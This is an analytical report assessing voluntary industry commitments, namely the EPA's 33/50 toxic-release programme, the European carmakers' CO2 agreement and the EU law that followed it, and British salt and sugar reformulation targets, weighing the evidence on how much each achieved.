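In its final record of the programme, the EPA (1999) counted 10,167 companies that could have joined. It had contacted 7,555 of them, starting with those that released the most.

| When the EPA first wrote | Companies | Joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 (largest polluters) | 509 | 328 | 64% |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| 1992 to 1994 | 2,512 | 140 | 6% |
| Never | 2,612 | 7 | under 1% |
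| Total | 10,167 | 1,294 | 13% |

GAO's 1994 count was slightly different, with more than 8,100 invitations and 1,242 participants. On either count, most companies declined, but those that joined had produced about 62 per cent of the 1988 releases.

The EPA put most of its follow-up effort into the first group, and the high joining rate in that group may mean that persistence works. But these were also the biggest polluters, with the most to fear from bad publicity and new rules, so the table does not show how much of the high rate was due to the agency's attention and how much to size.

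*An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation* (Arora and Cason, 1995) analysed the decisions of more than 7,000 companies. Large companies and those that released large amounts of the chemicals were more likely to join. Companies with high releases per dollar of sales were sometimes less likely to join, perhaps because changing their processes would have cost them more relative to their income. Members of Green Lights, an EPA programme for energy-efficient lighting, were also more likely to join. This looks like a selection effect, since a company that signs up for several such programmes may care more about its environmental reputation. *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (Arora and Cason, 1996) also found higher participation in industries closer to consumers, and concluded that firms joined partly to please customers.

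Innes and Sam found no such customer effect in a sample of 325 manufacturers, about half of which had joined. Companies that had faced enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and more frequent inspections also predicted joining. Companies with plants in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join. Innes and Sam take this as a sign that companies wanted to prevent stricter rules.

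Innes and Sam's evidence on boycotts is weaker. None of the companies in the sample had faced one, so they checked whether each company belonged to an industry with products on a published boycott list. Companies in those industries seemed more likely to join, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two models they used to test it, and only at the 10 per cent level.

A company with a poor record had good reason to want its regulator's goodwill, even though the EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from enforcement. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections at a company's plants by 37 per cent and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. The inspection estimate depends heavily on their adjustments for company size and other differences. Without those adjustments, the average number of inspections per plant rose by almost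 exactly the same amount for companies that joined as for those that did not.

Arora and Cason saw no favouritism in a much smaller set of cases. Of the 23 companies fined in 1993 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the eight participants received the highest fines. This sample is too small to rule out leniency elsewhere. Even if participants received no leniency, they may have joined in the hope of it.

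### What the EPA reported

By 1995, national releases of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 55 per cent, from 1,496 million pounds to 672 million. They had reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early. Participants had cut their releases by 64 per cent since 1988, compared with 40 per cent for other companies.

Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could compare with their 1988 releases, 593 met or exceeded their targets. Together, the 779 promised to cut releases by 370 million pounds and cut them by 507 million. They may have tried harder than they had to, or they may have promised less than they already planned. The 186 companies that missed their targets released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990, so signing evidently changed very little for them.

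In 1994, using figures up to 1992, GAO was sceptical about the programme's effect. Releases of the 17 targeted chemicals had fallen by 40 per cent since 1988, but about 40 per cent of that fall had happened before the programme began, and companies that never joined were responsible for about 26 per cent of it. Without their cuts, the programme would have missed its 1992 goal. Releases of chemicals outside the programme had also fallen by 34 per cent since 1988. The EPA replied that the gap between the two groups had opened after the call. From 1990 to 1992, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 29 per cent and releases of the others by 12 per cent.

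### Earlier cuts and a legal ban

Releases of two of the 17 chemicals would have fallen even without the government's call. Carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, called for countries to phase them out. The United States banned their production from the start of 1996. Releases of 1,1,1-trichloroethane alone fell from 201 million pounds in 1988 to less than 25 million in 1995.

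The EPA's own data allow a rough estimate of what is left for the call to explain.

| | Million pounds |
|---|---|
| Fall in all 17 chemicals, 1988 to 1995 | 824 |
| Less the fall before the call, 1988 to 1990 | 231 |
| Less the later fall in the two ozone-depleting chemicals | 160 |
| Less the later fall to expect in the other 15 chemicals | 273 |
| Left for the call to explain | about 160 |

The figure of 273 million pounds is based on the assumption that, without the call, the other 15 chemicals would have fallen by 25 per cent between 1990 and 1995, as chemicals outside the programme did. They actually fell by 40 per cent. On that assumption, the call accounts for about a fifth of the reported fall.

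The true figure could be lower, because the coming air standards gave companies a separate reason to cut the targeted chemicals. It could also be higher if companies that redesigned a process for the programme cut other chemicals at the same time, because the comparison would then understate the effect. The EPA pointed out that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by another 11 per cent in the year after the programme ended, while releases of the others barely changed. This would fit a lasting change in how companies worked, but the ban and the air standards could also explain it.

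Participants had also been cutting their releases faster than other companies before they joined, by 20 per cent between 1988 and 1990 compared with 7 per cent. If each group had kept up its yearly pace, participants would have cut their releases by a further 44 per cent by 1995 and other companies by 17 per cent, a gap of 27 percentage points. The actual cuts were 55 and 36 per cent, a gap of only 19 points, so this calculation shows no extra reduction from joining.

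Two years is a short period from which to project five, though, and participants may already have made their cheapest cuts. The calculation also doesn't explain why the other companies cut emissions so much faster after 1990. The ban and the air standards are plausible reasons. Arora and Cason suggest that the programme itself helped, because cleaner substitutes became easier to buy.

### Estimates from company and plant records

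National totals combine very different companies, so economists turned to the records of individual companies and plants. Most first estimated how likely each company or plant was to join, based on factors such as its size and past releases. They then used that estimate to correct for selection when comparing the releases of participants and non-participants.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies using data up to 1993. They found that participation reduced releases by a statistically significant amount, which Innes and Sam put at less than 19 per cent. Members of the industry's main trade association also had to join Responsible Care, which had similar goals, so the result may not apply to other industries.

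*Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excludes the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Including them risks crediting the programme with cuts that the ban required. For the other 15 chemicals, participation reduced releases in some industries but not in others, and the effect also depended on whether the chemicals went into air, water or land.

In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna worked with Damon, and later with Bi.) They controlled for the cuts each company had made before the call and for anything that affected all companies in a given year. With these controls, the effect that Madhu Khanna and Damon had found disappeared, and they concluded that releases were falling independently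 of the programme. However, their method would treat any effect the call had on all companies equally as part of the background trend.

Innes and Sam also allowed for year-to-year changes, but their estimate was far larger. In their data on 319 manufacturers, participation reduced toxicity-weighted releases by more than 45 per cent of participants' average 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in 1992, a year or so after the letters. Such large, fast cuts suggest that companies either had cheap options or had already planned some of the cuts.

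The sample may matter as much as the method. Before the programme, participants in Innes and Sam's data had cut their releases by about 18 per cent and non-participants by about 36 per cent, the opposite of the national pattern. In such a sample, allowing for earlier cuts would tend to make the programme look better rather than worse.

All these studies needed a definition of a participant. The EPA counted every plant of a company that joined, even if most of them had promised nothing. Bi and Khanna (2008), in a preliminary draft titled *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, matched 1,268 participating companies to 5,832 plants, only 1,033 of which had made their own commitment. In the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), they found that releases fell significantly faster at participating plants than at others.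 The effect was weaker in company-level data, so earlier studies may have understated it by counting thousands of uncommitted plants as participants.

According to the draft's provisional figures, which cover 12,463 plants, the yearly rate of reduction was 35 per cent higher at participating plants than at others. If a non-participating plant cut its releases by 10 per cent in a year, a participant would have cut them by 13.5 per cent. The effect extended beyond the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while those that joined later did not cut releases significantly more than plants that never joined.

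Vidovic and Khanna also used plant-level commitments in their 2011 study and found no effect. They looked only at companies that had joined, and compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that had not. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46 per cent at the committed plants and by 43 per cent at the rest. Because all the companies had joined, differences between companies that joined and those that did not cannot explain the result. But if a chief executive's promise led to cuts at all of a company's plants, the comparison would miss that effect. It is therefore better evidence that a plant's own pledge added little than that the company's promise achieved nothing. The 126 plants may also have been unusual, because the gap was wider among all the participating companies in the EPA's data, where committed plants cut their releases by 52 per cent and other plants by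 just under 40 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that participants changed how they worked. *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, another study of individual plants, found participants 38 per cent more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source. Adopting such practices is closer to what the EPA wanted than a fall in releases, which a company can achieve by making less or recycling more.

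### What holds under every method

The 55 per cent fall greatly overstates what the call achieved, whichever study is right. It includes cuts made from 1988 to 1990, which cannot have been a response to a letter that arrived in 1991. Even the most favourable estimate, by Innes and Sam, implies a reduction of about 335 million pounds when applied to every participant's 1990 releases, or two-fifths of the reported fall. This figure is rough because Innes and Sam weighted releases by toxicity.

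Studies reach different conclusions about whether joining led to further cuts, depending on their method. Bi and Khanna compared plants across many companies and found an effect, while Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within participating companies and found none. Adjusting for earlier cuts and yearly trends eliminated the effect in one sample of manufacturers, but a large effect remained after similar adjustments in another. The evidence best fits a modest effect, mostly among companies that joined in 1991. Innes and Sam's results and Bi and Khanna's draft both suggest that any effect the programme had came early.

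All these estimates measure the effect of joining the programme. To measure the effect of the call itself, researchers would need a group of similar companies that never received a letter. There were almost none, because the companies the EPA did not contact had produced only 6 per cent of the 1988 releases.

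## The European agreement on car emissions, 1998 to 2009

Companies in the 33/50 Program made individual commitments, and a public register showed what each released. Europe's carmakers instead made a joint commitment in July 1998. Their trade association, ACEA, pledged that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. They missed the target by 12 grams. In 2009 the European Union (EU) passed a law that set a target for each manufacturer. Official emissions figures then improved about twice as fast, though much of the improvement did not occur in actual driving.

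### From 167 grams to 140

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005. For a petrol car, that means burning about 5 litres per 100 kilometres. The Council, where national ministers vote on laws, backed the target in June 1996 but allowed until 2010, and said it preferred a voluntary agreement. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2012) recounts the bargaining that followed. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, first offered 167 grams by 2005, a 9 per cent cut, when the Commission wanted 25 per cent. In 1997 the European Parliament called for mandatory limits, and late that year the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, warned ACEA that such limits would not be in its interest. Early in 1998 ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008.

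The theory of regulatory threat predicts this sequence, and the industry's own papers support that reading. Milor (2025) used industry archives and found that the car lobby was divided and seemed to accept the agreement more under pressure than by choice, although campaigners took it as proof of the lobby's power. ACEA's board had to accept the deal unanimously (Coss, 1998), so any carmaker could have blocked it.

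In the text that ACEA signed, annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), the carmakers assumed that their commitment would be a complete substitute for any new law on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide, as long as they kept it. The Commission warned in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it would propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. Denmark wanted a law drafted at once and held in reserve, but the idea failed because it looked like a sign of bad faith. The carmakers were therefore threatened with a law that had not been drafted and had no date or known cost.

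ACEA also wanted its foreign rivals to make an equivalent effort. Japanese and Korean manufacturers sold about 15 per cent of the EU's new cars in 2000 and could have gained if ACEA's members alone had limited their cars' emissions. The Commission negotiated with their associations, JAMA and KAMA, and in 1999 both accepted the 140-gram target. They had until 2009 to meet it, partly because their cars had higher emissions to begin with.

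### One target for eleven companies

These deals addressed free riding by carmakers outside ACEA, but not by its own members. ACEA's eleven carmaking members agreed only to "make every endeavour to contribute", and none accepted an individual target. The agreement also provided that the Commission's official reports would not mention individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* objected that the costs would probably fall unevenly on the members, and that investors could not see how they would be divided.

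Under such a target, a company pays for all of its own improvement but moves the average only slightly. Daimler sold about 6 per cent of ACEA's cars in 2009, so cutting its own average by 20 grams would have lowered ACEA's by 1.2 grams. In Dawson and Segerson's model, one of two firms would rather meet the whole target alone than face a tax, but no ACEA carmaker was large enough to do that. Volkswagen's main brand, with about 14 per cent of ACEA's sales, would have had to cut its average by almost 90 grams to make up the final shortfall by itself.

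After the law replaced the agreement, the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) included a table of manufacturers. In 2009 Fiat's cars averaged 130 grams and Peugeot's 134, while Volkswagen's averaged 151 and Daimler's 167. The agreement had never set a target for Daimler, so the company had not broken a promise. A 140-gram target for every company would hardly have been fair, since Fiat sold mostly small cars and Daimler large ones. The members would have had to agree on each company's share of the reduction, and any extra cut that one accepted would have left less for its competitors to make.

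The campaign group Transport & Environment began publishing its own yearly reports on carmakers' progress to draw attention to the commitment's failure. The group says these reports were instrumental in bringing about the law (Transport & Environment, 2015). It has an interest in saying so, but its reports did name individual companies, which the official reports left out.

### An easy milestone and a late miss

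The table gives average emissions in grams per kilometre. The figures up to 1999 come from the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005), and the later ones from its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), which adjusts them for a small change in the test. The diesel shares come from the Commission's monitoring reports.

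| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | Diesel share of all new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 196 | 197 | 22% |
| 1996 | 183 | 193 | 199 | 22% |
| 1997 | 180 | 188 | 203 | 22% |
| 1998 | 178 | 189 | 202 | 25% |
| 1999 | 174 | 187 | 194 | 28% |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 31% |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 36% |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 41% |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 44% |
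| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 48% |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 49% |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 50% |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 52% |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 51% |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | 45% |

ACEA had estimated a range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and reached it three years early. But the range required a cut of only 15 to 20 grams in eight years, which left 25 to 30 grams for the last five years. ACEA also wrote that the estimate "does not constitute a commitment of any sort". Reaching the range early made a law less urgent just as progress was slowing. From 2000 to 2006, ACEA's average fell by only 1.6 grams a year.

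In 2005 the Commission reported that ACEA and JAMA had so far met all their obligations, although ACEA would now have to cut emissions by 2.8 per cent a year to reach 140 grams. A year later the required rate was 3.3 per cent. According to the Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006), ACEA and JAMA could give no firmer assurance than before that they would succeed. The Commission gave up on the voluntary approach in February 2007, almost two years before ACEA's deadline, writing in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that the agreement "did not succeed".

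ACEA averaged 152.3 grams in 2008, having made about 73 per cent of the promised cut. JAMA and KAMA, which had until 2009, missed their targets by only 2.6 and 1.8 grams, but in that extra year the financial crisis and government payments for scrapping old cars led people to buy smaller ones. In 2008 the three associations were within about 2 grams of each other.

The agreement probably did not cause much of even this partial progress. ACEA had predicted that its average emissions would fall slowly at first and faster later, as new technology reached the market. Instead, the fastest fall before the crisis came between 1998 and 2000, too soon for carmakers to have designed many new models in response to a deal signed in July 1998. ACEA's text had named direct-injection petrol and diesel engines as the main way to meet the target, and part of the promise seems to have described cars the companies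 already planned to sell.

Diesel cars generally emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars of the same size, and their market share more than doubled between 1995 and 2004. Over the same years, average emissions from all new cars fell by 23 grams per kilometre. The switch to diesel accounts for only 3 or 4 of those grams if we multiply the rise in diesel's share by the difference in emissions between the average diesel and petrol car. But this understates diesel's effect because the average diesel car was over 200 kilograms heavier, as buyers were using some of diesel's advantage to drive bigger cars.

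The Commission and the associations jointly concluded that technology had produced most of the fall in emissions, and the Commission considered the effect of fuel-economy labels and national taxes negligible. These conclusions make two rival explanations less likely, but they leave open whether carmakers would have introduced the same technology without the promise.

### A target for each manufacturer

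Stavros Dimas, the environment commissioner by 2007, wanted a legal limit of 120 grams by 2012. Carmakers, particularly German ones, lobbied successfully for 130, as DW's *EU Climate Goals Cut* (2007) reported. The resulting law was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). It applied to 65 per cent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. A manufacturer's target depended on the average mass of its cars, in kilograms:

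target = 130 + 0.0457 × (average mass − 1,372)

Based on the cars they sold in 2009, Fiat's target would have been 119 grams and Daimler's 135. Fiat's emissions were 11 grams above its target and Daimler's were 32 grams above.

Until 2018 a manufacturer that missed its target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram of excess, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company 4 grams over would owe €140 for every car it sold. If Daimler's emissions had still been at their 2009 level when the law applied in full, it would have owed about €2,800 per car, or almost €1.9 billion a year. From 2019 every excess gram cost €95 per car. Britain's later levy on soft drinks similarly charged each company according to its own products.

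The Commission also had to publish each manufacturer's target and result every year. Manufacturers could still share a target by forming a pool, but the pool had to name a manager who would pay if it missed the target. ACEA's target had no such arrangement. Other provisions were more generous to manufacturers. For example, each car emitting less than 50 grams counted as 3.5 cars in 2012 and 2013, which lowered a manufacturer's calculated average without any change to its other models.

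### Before and after the law

Official averages for all new cars sold in the EU show a clear acceleration.

| Period | Average at start and end (g/km) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998, before the agreement | 186 to 180 | 2.0 g |
| 1998–2006, under the agreement | 180 to 161.3 | 2.3 g |
| 2006–2009, law announced and passed | 161.3 to 145.7 | 5.2 g |
| 2009–2015, under the law | 145.7 to about 120 | 4.4 g |

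Emissions fell only slightly faster under the agreement than before it, and almost twice as fast under the law. The years from 2006 to 2009 are the hardest to interpret. Carmakers knew from February 2007 that a law was coming and may have started to prepare. But average emissions fell by 7.9 grams in 2009 alone, the year of the crisis and the scrapping payments, when the average new car became 36 kilograms lighter.

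National taxes had also begun to affect emissions. France and Finland both introduced car taxes based on carbon dioxide emissions in 2008. That year, average emissions from new cars fell by 9 grams per kilometre in France and 14 in Finland, compared with 5 in the EU as a whole. The price of crude oil also rose, from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to almost $100 in 2008, and was higher still for several years after 2010, although Europe's high fuel taxes softened the effect on drivers. Some buyers would have wanted more economical cars even if the EU had passed no law.

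Diesel's share rose again after the crisis, to 54.9 per cent in 2012. The European Environment Agency's *Monitoring CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2013) attributes the continuing fall in emissions to diesel and better technology. New cars were heavier than at any time in the previous nine years, so smaller cars cannot explain the progress after 2009.

The years after manufacturers met the 2015 target provide better evidence of the law's effect. The official average stopped falling and had risen to about 122 grams by 2019. It then dropped to about 108 in 2020, when a target of 95 grams took effect. Subsidies for electric cars contributed, but the timing suggests that manufacturers did roughly what each deadline required.

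### The laboratory and the road

All these figures come from laboratory tests, whose results depend heavily on the procedure. ACEA noted in its own text that a new test had raised measured emissions by an average of 9 per cent while emissions on the road stayed the same. For a car that emits 186 grams, the increase is about 17 grams, which is more than the amount by which ACEA missed its target.

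The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel use. It found that new cars emitted less than 10 per cent more on the road than in the test in 2001, but around 40 per cent more in 2015. Manufacturers had learned to prepare their test cars carefully, and some technologies saved more fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. For instance, engines that switch off when the car stops did well in the test because the car stood still for much of it.

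With a gap of 9 per cent, the official 170 grams of 2001 were roughly 185 on the road, and with a gap of 40 per cent, the official 120 grams of 2015 were roughly 167. The official average fell by 50 grams over that period, but emissions on the road fell by only about 18.

The comparison of periods is even more sensitive to the size of the gap between test and road emissions. If the gap was 20 per cent in 2009, road emissions fell by about 1.3 grams a year both before and after that date, so the decline did not speed up. If it was 25 per cent, they fell by about 0.4 grams a year before 2009 and 2.5 after. The law clearly improved manufacturers' test results, but it had a much smaller effect on road emissions. Because payments now depended on the test result, the law also gave manufacturers more reason to exploit the procedure. It required the Commission to review the test so that it would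 better reflect real driving, and the EU began introducing a stricter test in 2017.

### What the agreement left behind

A voluntary agreement that misses its target can still make the next law easier to write. In 2000 the EU required member states to record the emissions, mass and manufacturer of every new car, so that it could check the carmakers' progress. The 2009 regulation describes itself as building on this "well-established process". The agreement also produced information about what was feasible. In 2003 ACEA said that 120 grams by 2012 would be too expensive, but its preliminary estimate was that better vehicle technology could lower the average to about 133 grams, only 3 grams above the target later set by law.

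However, the EU adopted the monitoring rules by law and could have done so without any promise from carmakers. It had required manufacturers to measure and publish carbon dioxide emissions since 1993. The promise may also have delayed the limits Parliament wanted in 1997. The 2009 law took eight years from the Commission's announcement to full application. On the same timetable, a law announced in early 1998, when ACEA made its offer, would have applied in full by 2006.

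That loss is real only if the law could have passed. Ministers had said in 1996 that they preferred an agreement, so a proposal for a law in 1998 might well have failed in the Council. Denmark's plan to keep a law in reserve would have been a smaller step, and could have saved the two years the EU spent legislating after the Commission gave up on the carmakers' promise.

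## Salt and sugar in British food

In 2006 Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) published separate salt targets for 85 types of food, so anyone could check a loaf of bread or a packet of cereal against the target for that food. ACEA's members, by contrast, shared one target, and no single carmaker was accountable for missing it.

British governments have since made two more calls to much the same companies. Under the Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011, firms chose their own pledges. In 2016 the government asked them to cut the sugar in their products by 20 per cent by 2020. That year it also announced a tax on sugary soft drinks, so the results of the voluntary target and the tax can be compared over the same period.

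### Salt targets by type of food

In 1994 a government advisory committee recommended lowering average salt intake from 9 grams a day to 6, because salt raises blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart disease and stroke. The government rejected the advice. *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* reports that 22 experts responded in 1996 by forming a campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health (CASH), which later worked alongside the Food Standards Agency (FSA). After another scientific committee endorsed the 6-gram target in 2003, the FSA set out to reach it by 2010.

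According to *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, the FSA took account of technical limits, food safety and taste, and set each target at a level that the less salty products in the category had already reached. This made it hard for manufacturers to argue that a target was impossible. The targets also gave each company some assurance that its competitors would cut salt too. When all brands cut salt together, customers' tastes gradually adjust.

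The FSA tracked companies' progress through their own reports, but it also kept a database of the salt in processed foods and commissioned surveys of how much salt people ate. CASH published surveys naming the saltiest brands, so a company that ignored its target risked bad publicity. In 2009 many large retailers and manufacturers said they had already met their 2010 targets, and the FSA set tougher ones for 2012.

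*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that between 2004 and 2011 salt levels fell by 57 per cent in breakfast cereals and 25 per cent in sweet biscuits. Bread, the largest source of salt in the British diet, had about 20 per cent less salt in 2011 than in 2001. But the bread comparison starts two years before the programme and five years before its first targets, so some of that fall may have happened too early for the FSA to have caused it.

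### What people actually ate

About 93 per cent of the sodium a person consumes leaves the body in urine, so researchers can estimate salt intake from all the urine passed in 24 hours. *National Diet and Nutrition Survey* (Ashford, Jones and colleagues, 2020) brings together the English surveys of adults aged 19 to 64.

| Survey | People tested | Average salt intake (g/day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 445 | 8.1 |
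| 2008/09 | 688 | 7.5 |
| 2009/10 | 109 | 7.4 |
| 2010/11 | 109 | 6.9 |
| 2011/12 | 725 | 7.7 |
| 2012/13 | 155 | 7.0 |
| 2014 | 689 | 7.2 |
| 2018/19 | 596 | 7.5 |

These are geometric means, which give less weight to the few people with very salty diets. The ordinary average for 2018/19 was 8.4 grams, 40 per cent above the recommended maximum.

Only one change between consecutive surveys was statistically significant, the fall from 8.1 to 7.5 grams between 2005/06 and 2008/09. The timing fits both the first targets and the FSA's public education campaign, which ran from 2004 to 2009. The share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34 to 43 per cent after the campaign. The surveys cannot separate the effects of the targets from those of the campaign, and they have no comparison group of people whose food came from companies that received no targets.

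The urine surveys show no trend in sodium intake from 2008/09 to 2018/19. But *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, which used food diaries, found that intake fell by 16 per cent between 2008/09 and 2016/17, mostly because products contained less sodium and only slightly because people chose different foods.

Food diaries don't reliably capture the salt people add while cooking or at the table, which is one reason Ashford and colleagues prefer urine samples. This added salt may not be enough to explain the gap between the two measures. If four-fifths of salt came from the foods in the diaries, a 16 per cent cut in salt from those foods would have lowered total intake by about 13 per cent. The urine surveys are consistent with anything from a 6 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise. So either people added more salt themselves or the diaries overstate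 the fall. Companies may well have kept their promises on recipes without much further benefit to the public.

### The Responsibility Deal

A coalition government took office in 2010 and moved nutrition policy from the FSA to the Department of Health. In March 2011 the department launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which covered food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. As *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* recounts, the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, argued that partnership would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

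Organisations that joined the Responsibility Deal accepted five general commitments, such as encouraging people to eat a healthier diet. They then picked specific pledges from a list and wrote their own plans for delivering them. By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up to pledges. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* reports that industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats in the plenary group, which shaped the working groups and, through them, the pledges. Signatories tended to prefer informing consumers over changing what they sold. None of the food pledges was specifically about sugar, and none restricted marketing.

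Salt targets continued after the change of government, with new ones in 2011 and 2014, but companies gained more freedom over how to set and monitor them.

The Department of Health paid for an independent evaluation by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The study of the food pledges, *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015), had no comparison group because the deal covered the whole country. Knai and colleagues read each signatory's delivery plan and judged whether it would have taken the listed actions anyway. Two people rated each plan independently and called in a third if they disagreed. A plan to add 10 per cent more vegetables to a company's dishes by a set date would count as a result of the deal, but a statement that the company had been cutting calories for years would not.

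| Was the action a result of the deal? | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly | 116 | 37% |
| No, already done or under way | 114 | 37% |

The deal may therefore have prompted between about a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the 312 actions. Almost half of the signatories to the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the raters credited none of these plans to the deal. Companies had been lowering salt since the FSA's programme began, though, so that earlier call may have prompted some of the reductions that made the 2011 call look redundant.

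Knai and colleagues accepted the plans as written, which probably made the deal look more effective, since a company could present an old project as a new one. Their method could also miss a benefit, because a firm that was already cutting salt might have stopped without the deal, and a plan written in 2011 cannot show that. The count also gives a leaflet the same weight as a new recipe for a best-selling loaf.

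Most progress reports were unavailable or incomplete. The reports that organisations filed online for 2014 overwrote their 2013 reports. Signatories to the calorie pledge did not have to compare their work with what they had done before joining, and only one did. The Food and Drink Federation (FDF), the manufacturers' trade association, said that companies had removed a lot of sugar under this pledge, but Knai and colleagues found no evidence for this in the progress reports.

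### Did the deal slow the fall in salt?

A voluntary scheme can do harm if it replaces a better one. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, argued that this one did. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before a policy and tests whether the trend changes when the policy starts. In its simplest form:

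intake = *a* + *b* × (years since 2003) + *c* × (years since 2011, or 0 before then)

Here *a* is the level in 2003, *b* is the yearly change before the deal, and *b* + *c* is the yearly change after it. Men's intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year before the deal and by 0.11 afterwards, so *c* is 0.09. For women, the fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07, so *c* is 0.05. After seven years, men would be eating about 0.6 grams a day more than if the old trend had continued, and women about 0.35 grams more.

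Laverty and colleagues put these differences into a model of the population's health. They estimated that by 2018 the deal had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer, at a cost of about £160 million.

The method has no control group, so it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the deal. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes called that assumption plausible but impossible to verify. It is also a strong assumption, because a steady fall of 0.20 grams a year from 2011 would have taken men's salt intake from 8.9 grams to about 6 by 2025, well below their recommended maximum of 7. Companies usually make the easiest cuts first, and the nutritionist Tom Sanders, who has worked as a consultant to the food industry, said progress had stalled partly because many people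 dislike unsalted food and because salt helps preserve it.

The estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed around 2011, such as the end of the education campaign in 2009. Each survey tested different people, the samples were fairly small, and many of those invited did not take part.

The timing is an even bigger problem. In Ashford and colleagues' analysis, published the following year, the last significant fall ended in 2008/09, more than two years before the deal. A model that allows the trend to change only in 2011 will attribute an earlier slowdown to 2011. The averages for 2009/10 and 2010/11 are lower still, which would support Laverty and colleagues' finding, but each comes from only 109 people.

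Another interpretation is that the turning point came later. Queen Mary University of London's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18* reports that intake fell from 9.38 grams in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 by 2018, and attributes the rise to the government's handover of responsibility for salt. On those figures, however, intake was still falling three years after the handover. Ashford and colleagues found no statistically significant change between 2014 and 2018/19. Older published figures can also mislead because, as Public Health England's *New PHE data on salt consumption levels* explains, laboratory methods changed and the government had to correct the earlier surveys.

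The deal failed to get salt intake falling again, but the evidence that it caused the slowdown is much weaker. Better evidence will take years. The health minister Baroness Merron said in January 2026 that the next urine survey would start late that year and report in 2029 (Parallel Parliament, *Food*, 2026).

### Twenty per cent less sugar

The 2016 call was more specific than the Responsibility Deal. Public Health England (PHE), then the government's public health agency, asked every part of the food industry to cut sugar by 20 per cent by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's sugar intake. These included biscuits, breakfast cereals, cakes, chocolate, ice cream, puddings, sweets and yogurts. PHE measured progress itself, using shop sales data, so companies could not leave out bad results.

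The final official report, *Sugar reduction* (2022), found that the average sugar content of these foods had fallen by 3.5 per cent since 2015. In food from restaurants, cafés and takeaways it had fallen by 0.2 per cent since 2017. Part of this small reduction came from changes in what people bought rather than from new recipes. The average sugar content of sweet spreads, for example, fell by 10.1 per cent largely because people bought more peanut butter, which contains less sugar than jam or chocolate spread.

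The total amount of sugar sold in these foods rose by 7.1 per cent because people bought more of them. A target for sugar per 100 grams does not stop a company from selling more chocolate. The data include the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people ate at home more, but Sustain, which campaigns for stricter rules, points out in *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* that the rise had already begun by 2019.

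The official report could not test whether its results were statistically significant. It also reused the previous year's nutrition data for 426 products, so it may have missed some late improvements. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 3.5 and 20 per cent.

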